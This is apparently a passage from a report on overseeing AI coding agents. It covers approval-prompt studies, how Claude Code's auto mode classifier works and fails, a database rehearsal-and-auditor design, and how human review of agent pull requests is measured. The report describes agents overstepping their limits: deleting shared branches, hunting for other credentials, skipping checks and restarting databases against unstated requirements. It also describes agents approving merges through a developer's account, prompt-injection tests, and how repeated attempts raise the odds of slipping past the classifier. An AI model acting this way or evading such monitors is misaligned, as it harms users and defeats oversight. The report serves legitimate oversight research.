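*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people get more information. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains raw invoice data that the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

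Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions on requests like this, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
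| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Organising them this way made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

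Because half the requests were malicious, the volunteers expected trouble, and these error rates would not carry over to a day of mostly harmless commands. The extra time and refusals would matter much more on such a day. At 33 seconds each, 100 informative prompts would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. A user is unlikely to spend that long on routine commands, so informative prompts need a filter or access limits to keep most requests from reaching people.

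More detail can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Participants were checking an agent's answers to questions, so the result may not hold for approving dangerous commands. It is still a reason to test a new approval prompt by measuring what people catch instead of asking them whether it feels clearer.

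The timing of a prompt matters as well as its content. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of how long people take to check and repair an agent's work to choose a few points at which the agent should pause. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit came from catching a mistake before the agent built further steps on it. A check a few steps later helps with ordinary errors, but it is too late for a command that permanently deletes data.

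Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice can be consistent with its study if people see few such requests and each request shows what will change. A team could test its own reviewers with the study's method, much as a SOC could plant wrong verdicts in its queue.

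## Automated approval: Claude Code's auto mode and a database experiment

The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study is part of a Claude Code setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting in March 2026 as a preview for teams and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

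### How auto mode decides

Each action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter.

1. Claude Code looks for a matching rule that the user has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "allow" rule lets it run, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

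2. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, as well as edits to most files in the project folder. Developers can usually inspect and undo these edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A fast first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.

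4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions never reach this slower stage, which saves time and money.

The classifier follows rules written in ordinary language. By November, the default list of blocked actions had dozens of entries, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and disabling security tests. The classifier is also instructed to judge what a command would do, regardless of how the agent packages it. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should examine the script.

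The defaults have changed since the launch. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the blocked actions. By November, auto mode allowed these pushes by default in the repository where the agent was working. GitHub's branch protection can still block them, so a team that relied on the classifier to do so would now need to check its GitHub settings.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

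When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the agent's earlier commands and the project's standing instructions. It removes all of the agent's messages to the user and the results of its commands. Anthropic did this so that the agent's own text could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

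Removing the results also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file's contents, so they cannot mislead it. It does receive the agent's attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough for it to block the action.

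Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When given the agent's messages and the command results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overreached. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. The user's messages are therefore necessary, because a deletion that would be a mistake in one session may be exactly what the user requested in another.

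This design prevents the classifier from checking facts the agent has looked up. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. The classifier also can't read a script that was already in the project, so it would have trouble with a command such as "make clean", whose effect depends on the project's files.

Anthropic has since filled one of these gaps. When a command would discard unsaved changes to the code, the Claude Code software first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

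A separate filter scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran without any permission checks, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

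### Vague requests that became destructive commands

Most of the dangerous actions that worry Anthropic involve no attacker. The agent is trying to finish the job and goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic published several examples adapted from its internal incident log:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
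- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.
- An agent encountered a login error and began searching through settings and files for other access tokens, which could have been meant for different tasks.
- A deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

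In each case, the action relates to what the user wanted, and a developer glancing at a prompt might well approve it. The classifier has the narrower task of deciding whether the user authorised that particular action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a general request that Claude "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but a specific request to "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to outsiders, stay in place whatever the user says in the conversation. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

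The classifier also treats restrictions the user states in the conversation as binding, so if the user writes "don't push", it should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. That would have helped with Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, but it has a weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in other tools. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the restriction, so it can lose the restriction when Claude Code shortens a long session. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code stores outside the conversation.

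### When control returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without getting around the block. The user can open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

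The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in a test described below, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 84% after ten. Real attempts at the same goal probably resemble each other, so the chance should rise more slowly.

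In the March design, Claude Code ended a session running without a user when it reached the limit. According to the November documentation, it instead refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient for overnight tasks, but it removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps looking for another way to do something dangerous.

When the classifier returns no usable answer, for example because a request times out, Claude Code blocks the action.

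A team can also require human approval for certain actions by writing an "ask" rule. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss variations. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push" does not catch a push with an option between the two words. Teams can add a program that inspects the full command, or use server settings to restrict who can push.

### How often the classifier is wrong

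Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on 25 March 2026. Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. To measure how often the classifier allowed actions it should have blocked, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached and generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
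|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged. It therefore reduces false alarms at the price of more misses.

An example shows why Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the two stages together catch about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless actions (0.004 × 9,990), so about one block in six is correct. The first stage alone would catch about 9 dangerous actions but block about 850 harmless ones, so only about one block in 90 would be correct. Adding the second stage therefore prevents roughly 800 unnecessary blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action.

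When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is told and usually tries something else without a person having to read the block. A false alarm therefore mostly leads to a retry, so more false alarms are acceptable than if a person had to read all 48 blocked actions, which could cause the approval fatigue that auto mode is meant to prevent.

But it also means that a large number of blocks is weak evidence that the classifier is catching harmful actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of containing a block, so all of Gusto's blocks could be false alarms. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to know whether they were.

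The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about 9 misses out of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or a later check had flagged them, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, and classifiers tend to do better on cases they were tuned on.

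In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, it treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

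This helps explain why the miss rate varies so much between tests. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the study with 1,053 testers, where the danger was meant to be clear. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Some of the improvement came on attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, so it was not just the result of fitting the classifier to known cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on tasks designed to leave the user's permission ambiguous.

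### The comparison of flagged sessions

Tests on selected commands can't show whether people who use auto mode suffer less damage. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of real sessions from May and June. The company started with sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action.

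On the 10-point severity scale, a harmless change to a temporary file scored 0, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Actions at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. The auto-mode rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is valuable because it concerns real work, where developers had something to lose. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advised at the time against relying on auto mode for sensitive work. A developer about to change a production database may therefore have switched to manual approval. Severe accidents would then be more common in manual sessions even if the two kinds of review were equally good, because more of those sessions could affect a live system. The bias could also favor manual approval,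 if cautious developers preferred it and kept their agents away from anything dangerous.

The flagging may have distorted the result. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have no advantage. The systems could have flagged auto-mode sessions more often if those sessions ran longer and contained more minor things to flag. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions less often, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than the published one.

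It is also unclear how much human review "manual" sessions involved. Many users had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have reviewed some of the harmful actions in those sessions. Such actions would still count as harm under the settings people used, but not as failures of human judgement.

A better comparison would assign the mode at random. For example, Anthropic could introduce a new default to a random half of its users first and count serious accidents per session in both halves. Users given the new default could still switch back, but the two groups would be doing similar work at the start.

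Anthropic still advises that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its March article, the company acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully. Auto mode blocks production deployments by default, but a specific enough request, such as one to deploy a named version to a named system, can lift the block. The request then counts as the user's approval, and they may never see the command that carries out the deployment. Following Anthropic's advice therefore takes some setup, such as an ask rule or manual mode, which would show the user the command before it runs.

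### A database experiment with three separate roles

A command that the user has fully authorised can still cause an outage, and on a database this can happen in many ways. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested whether AI models could safely change live databases that run on Postgres, a widely used database system. PostgresAI sells monitoring and consulting for such databases, and its founder and chief executive, Nikolay Samokhvalov, wrote the article. The company's stated goal is for one experienced engineer to oversee 1,000 database clusters while AI does the work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this can be safe.

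Each test cluster had two servers: a primary, which accepts changes, and a standby, which continuously copies them. Simulated users kept the cluster busy while the model worked. PostgresAI wanted to test operations that are valid in themselves but go wrong because of the state of the system:

- Adding a rule to a table can require locking the table. If a slow report is already using it, the change has to wait, and every new query then queues behind the change.
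- Some settings have to change on the standby first. If the primary gets a higher value before the standby does, the standby stops applying new data until someone restarts it with a matching value.
- An index, which speeds up searches, can look unused on the primary while queries on the standby depend on it.
- Deleting a table takes milliseconds in a test copy with 128 rows. In one scenario with a production table of 5.1 tebibytes, the deletion can hold up the standby.

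A model can produce the right commands and still make these mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement not to restart the database. Three of those attempts broke the live primary. In the other two, a limit the model had set for itself stopped the change during a rehearsal. Across all models and tasks, models acting alone harmed live databases 13 times.

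PostgresAI's alternative divides the work among an Analyst, an Auditor and an Actor. The Analyst is an AI model with no write access to the live database. It investigates the problem, drafts a change request and rehearses the change on a copy of the cluster. The Auditor, a separate model, weighs the request against measurements from the rehearsal, much as AIDA's separate Judge weighs a proposal against evidence. It can approve the request, reject it or send it back.

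The Actor is an ordinary program that runs each step of the rehearsal and then applies only the steps the Auditor has approved. No other component can write to the live database, so the approval gate is enforced, and an Analyst that ignored the Auditor could not carry out its plan. In auto mode, by contrast, the agent usually works with the user's access, so once an action has passed the classifier, only other limits can stop it.

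The rehearsal is itself a gate. If a change breaks a query, leaves other users waiting for a lock or stops the standby from copying, the program halts the change without relying on a model's judgement. This is a verify-before-act check with much better evidence than the text of a command. Auto mode's classifier can tell from the text that a command changes a production database, but not that a slow report is using the table.

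### Twelve of thirteen harms blocked

PostgresAI tested the three-role design by replaying the changes that models had already made to the primary when acting alone. It did not rerun the whole set of tasks with the three roles in place. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378 (99.7%).

Thirteen harms are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Blocking 12 of them is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 99%, and that range assumes the 13 cases were independent. They probably weren't, because at least three came from the same model making the same kind of mistake on the same task, and a design that catches one such mistake will tend to catch the others.

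PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and "in-sample", meaning that it tested the design on cases it had already studied. The replay also can't show how a model would behave if it knew an Auditor would check its work. The model might take more care, or it might propose riskier changes and leave the Auditor to find the problems.

PostgresAI calls the 378 approved or wrongly blocked changes "safe or unclassified", so some may have done harm that its measurements didn't establish. If so, the design would have approved some harmful changes that the catch rate doesn't include.

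The design blocked only one of the 378 harmless changes, so 12 of its 13 blocks were right, compared with the one in six calculated for auto mode. Most of this apparent advantage comes from harmful changes being much more common in the replay, at 13 in 391. If only 10 in 10,000 changes were harmful, the same error rates would mean about 9 correct blocks and 26 wrong ones, so about one in four would be right.

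### What a rehearsal can miss

Rehearsing a change on a copy reveals only the problems that the copy can reproduce. In one run, Grok 4.7 deleted indexes that appeared unused on the primary, which crippled a standby that was using them to answer queries. Checks on the primary alone found nothing wrong. PostgresAI also found that a function creating temporary tables worked well on a quiet database but caused delays when thousands of idle connections were open. A copy therefore needs a standby and realistic amounts of data and traffic, which make it more expensive to run. PostgresAI also sells software for this kind of testing. *Postgres.AI Bot. Towards LLM OS for Postgres* (Samokhvalov, 2024) described an earlier product that tested its suggestions on quick copies supplied by the company's own DBLab Engine.

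Good measurements can also mislead the model that reviews them. GLM 5.3 approved a change that finished quickly on a small table but would have locked the full-sized table for a dangerously long time. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite error, blocking almost everything because it overreacted to random variation in the measurements. For most models, evidence from the copy helped clear up false alarms. A team that replaces its Auditor with a cheaper model should therefore remeasure the rates of both wrong approvals and false alarms.

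Rehearsal also can't detect that a change is unwanted. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's records, the deletion may run on the copy without delays or broken queries. Catching this mistake requires comparing the change with the original request, which auto mode's classifier does, though it sometimes gets it wrong. The two checks catch different faults, so a team could reasonably use both.

PostgresAI's design follows the principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this principle is centuries older than computers, and cites a warning that it fails if agents can pass approvals through one another. For example, an Analyst that could instruct the Auditor would in effect be approving its own work.

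The same paper argues that researchers who test a safeguard built on language models must report how much the results vary between runs, because a single run is not enough to measure how well the safeguard works. In PostgresAI's experiment, two of the five attempts at the restart task stopped in rehearsal. Someone who had seen only one of those two could have concluded that the model was safe to run unsupervised on that task.

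The remaining misses matter more at the scale PostgresAI has in mind. Suppose 1,000 clusters each need one change a day, and one change in 1,000 is harmful. A design that blocks 12 of 13 harmful changes would let one reach a live database about every 13 days. If the true catch rate were 67%, one would get through about every three days.

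## Pull requests written by AI agents: who reviews them and what gets through

Auto mode and PostgresAI's rehearsals check an action just before it happens. Code usually goes through another check later, when someone reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it. Researchers have used review records from public GitHub projects to count how often people look at agent-written code. In one large sample from early 2026, about seven in eight merged agent pull requests had received some human review, though often only from the developer who had asked for the work. Researchers can't tell from these records what share of faulty changes the reviewers stopped.

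### How researchers identify agents and reviewers

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Much of the later research uses a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The dataset includes comments and reviews for this subset.

GitHub has no dependable record of whether an agent wrote a change. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, but Claude Code, Codex and most Cursor pull requests come from the developer's own account. Researchers therefore look for traces, such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a signature in the description. When they compare agent and human pull requests, the "human" group is everything without such a trace, so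 it may include some AI-written changes.

When a bot account opens a pull request, the author field lists the agent instead of the developer who asked for the work. Farrag inferred that developer from assignments, review requests and "Requested by" lines, but this method also identified colleagues who had only been asked to review.

Whether agent pull requests are merged more often than human ones can depend on the comparison group. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers 27,842 agent pull requests that did not disclose the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of them, compared with 78.9% of human ones. But within the same repository, the agent pull requests were merged about 4 percentage points less often than human ones. Agents were probably more active in repositories that merge most of the pull requests they receive.

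Reviews are also hard to identify. Researchers exclude bots and count the remaining comments and decisions, but this may miss a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without commenting. The count can also include comments that aren't reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 28% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check.

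### Unreviewed merges became rarer

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 public repositories that had at least ten stars and contained both agent and human pull requests. They retrieved 2,860 of these and followed them until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the same share for human pull requests stayed near 14%.

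In every month, the median project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether agents or people had written them. The high overall rate early on came from a minority of projects, and that minority shrank. In May 2025, 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them unreviewed, but by February 2026 only 13% did.

Projects that skipped some reviews seem to have decided which to skip by how risky the change looked. In these projects, 69% of agent pull requests that changed tests got no human review, compared with 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Leaving test changes unreviewed is riskier than it looks, because the agent may have deleted a failing test or set it to be skipped.

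The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. The extra time allows for more review, but the pull requests may only have spent it waiting in a queue.

### Whether the developer who asked for the work counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review.

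| People in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures give every project equal weight and cover the whole period from about May 2025, so the share with no review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.

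Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on who counts as its author. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, someone other than the author reviewed 25.4% of agent pull requests (4.6 + 20.8), about half the 48.0% for human ones (18.7 + 29.3). If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%, considerably higher than the human one.

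Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The better one depends on the purpose of the review. A developer who asked an agent for code may well notice its coding errors, but is poorly placed to notice that the request itself was a mistake, and their review alone would not satisfy the two-person rule. GitHub takes the stricter view for Copilot and does not let the developer who requested the work approve it. The 65.5% figure probably also overstates how much code people inspected, because a developer can appear in the discussion just by telling the agent to try again.

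The person who submits an agent's pull request often merges it too. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of the accepted agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the accepted human ones.

### Why another study found much less human review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review, by a person or an AI, for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset. AI tools alone had reviewed another 23%, so about 84% showed no human involvement. Later papers sometimes understate this finding by citing 61.4% as the share without human review.

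Several differences help explain the gap between this figure and Agarwal and colleagues' 12%:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Duma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Merged only | All, including those that nobody merged |
| Repositories | At least ten stars, with both agent and human pull requests | More than 100 stars, with at least one agent pull request |
| Latest data | February 2026 | July 2025 |
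| Approval without a comment | May count as a review | Counts as no review |

The period studied matters because Agarwal and colleagues also found that more than half of merged agent pull requests went unreviewed in mid-2025. The choice of repositories matters at least as much. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories for which they had both agent and human pull requests, the share of agent pull requests with no recorded review fell from 61.4% to 28.9%, compared with 34.5% for human pull requests in the same repositories.

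In the same repositories, 69.9% of agent pull requests and 69.2% of human ones showed no human involvement, so little visible review was normal whoever wrote the code. Among reviewed pull requests, people alone handled 25% of the human ones but only 8% of the agent ones, which usually involved AI reviewers.

### Whether reviewers became less watchful

A pull request can count as reviewed even if the reviewer barely looks at it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

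| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same repositories, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The median wait for a review of an agent pull request rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had longer queues and inspected each change less actively.

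The study also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most, and interpreted this as a sign of habituation, which resembles approval fatigue. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems approve more and write less. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

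A follow-up study slightly weakens the case for habituation. Although the same reviewers wrote fewer comments, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found no significant decline in the comments' vocabulary, technical detail or requests for specific action.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of this one, but both can be true because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes lighter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) similarly reports that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, human review comments per line of code fell as the amount of code grew. That measure also falls if agents write longer code that needs no extra comment, so it's weak evidence of careless review.

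### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for faults that reviewers had missed by searching popular AIDev repositories for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. A candidate had to be labelled as a fix, merge within 30 days and change at least one of the same files, excluding files such as changelogs that almost every change touches.

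Two changes can affect the same file without one repairing the other, so two of the researchers classified 50 pairs by hand, and an AI model classified the rest. One of the two researchers then rechecked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes.

Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. In a shorter period with data on both agent and human pull requests, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

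The true rates of faulty merges are probably higher. The method misses slower repairs, repairs in other files, and faults that nobody noticed or bothered to fix. The comparison could also be misleading if people find or repair one group's faults more readily. The same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges, and developers may get a fault fixed sooner when it takes only one short request.

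Pull requests that received more review were more likely to need a fix. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and decisions as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and more attempts, and some of their faults remain after both, rather than because review causes faults. A team could review pull requests with many commits again before merging them.

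### Why maintainers reject agent pull requests

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the history of 353 rejected agent pull requests. In 35.7%, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer reported that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Some or all of those may also have been rejected for faults, so the total share that maintainers rejected for faults could be from about 36% to 69%.

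The researchers also read 364 merged pull requests. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer had asked for revisions or added corrections before the merge. Review worked in these cases, but a merge rate doesn't distinguish them from pull requests accepted unchanged. The share varied by agent, from 29 of 49 for Copilot to 1 of 167 for Codex. Developers may have corrected Codex's work before opening the pull request, in which case GitHub would have no record of the corrections.

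Merge rates also depend on who can merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, reports that five repositories merged 41% of agent pull requests and 80% of human ones. Among changes approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% and 96%. Reviewers approved fewer agent changes (35% compared with 53%), but the rest of the gap came from people merging their own unapproved work. In one repository, human authors did this with 136 of 145 unapproved pull requests. Almost all the agent pull requests in the comparison came from Devin, which uses a bot account.

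### How often agent pull requests show evidence of testing

A reviewer can judge a change more easily if the pull request shows how someone tested it. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 agent pull requests with similar human ones from the same repositories. The study's tool looked for evidence at four levels, from tests of a single piece of code to signs that the change met its original requirement. It found fewer gaps in this evidence in the agent pull requests at every level, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although Dautovi and Wu had expected more.

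The result is too unreliable to settle the question. Dautovi and Wu had required the tool to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two human raters also agreed poorly with each other. At three of the levels, an AI model read the pull request and made the judgement, so a tidy description could have raised the agents' scores. The fourth level used a fixed rule that checked for test files. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, new tests and linked issues, the difference at that level could have been due to chance. A pull request with no test record may also still have been tested.

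In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They looked for credible testing and for a person who would take responsibility for the change. But they reported making largely the same checks on both kinds of pull request.

### Why merge and rejection rates are not catch rates

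Two projects can have the same merge rate but catch different shares of faulty pull requests. Suppose each receives 100 pull requests from agents, 20 of them faulty, and merges 70. One project rejects 18 faulty changes and 12 duplicates, for a catch rate of 90%. The other rejects 6 faulty changes and 24 duplicates, for a catch rate of 30%.

Combining the studies doesn't give a reliable catch rate for review. Peralta and colleagues started from 3,620 rejected and 6,179 merged pull requests. If 35.7% of the rejections were for faults, review stopped about 1,290 faulty changes. If 4.5% of the merged pull requests later needed a fix, review missed about 280. It would then seem to catch 82% of faulty changes.

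That figure is correct only if every fault in the merged changes was fixed within 30 days. If the changes contained ten times as many faults as were fixed in that time, the catch rate would be about 32%. The calculation also includes faults that automated tests found, not reviewers, and omits faults that reviewers corrected before merging. Measuring the catch rate requires changes whose faults are known in advance, as in the experiments in the next section.

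### What public projects can tell about companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Outsiders cannot see most of the reviews of that code, and public projects are a poor guide to how often they happen. A company can require an approval for every merge and assign a reviewer, whereas an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who can ignore a pull request. Company reviewers may also discuss a change in a meeting or a chat, and they may face more pressure to ship it.

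Bodkin and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies are moving away from human code review. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes a process at Anthropic in which automatic reviews do much of the checking and people step in only for exceptions. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work on it would stop. Such an audit could reveal that nobody understands a change, which an approval record can't, but it would not show how many faults got through.

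In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. Manji estimates that agents were involved in at least 83.6% of them. Only 29% carried an explicit sign of an agent, so a researcher relying on those signs would have missed most of the pull requests involving agents.

From 3 October 2026, GitHub's settings required every merge into the main branch to be approved by an account other than the author's. All 263 merges that Manji checked from this period had this approval, but for 71 of them (27%), it came only from an agent using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which, and on GitHub each one looks like an ordinary approval by the technical lead.

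The 27% comes from one small startup, so it is weak evidence about other companies. But the case shows a weakness in all the GitHub studies, which would count those 71 approvals as reviews by a second person. If open-source developers also let agents review through their accounts, part of the apparent recovery in human review since mid-2025 could be agent reviews. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

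Manji recommends recording who made each decision separately from which account submitted it. A company with a sign-off rule like the one Amazon disputes would need this record to tell whether a senior engineer approved a change or an agent did so in that engineer's name.

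## What human reviewers, tests and scanners find in AI-written code

Experiments can measure what reviewers catch more closely than GitHub's records can. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code. In one, the researchers planted faults but did not count how many the reviewers found. In the other, they scored the reviewers' decisions but did not present the code as AI-written. Studies of tests, scanners and AI reviewers provide better evidence on detection.

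### How people read code labelled as AI-written

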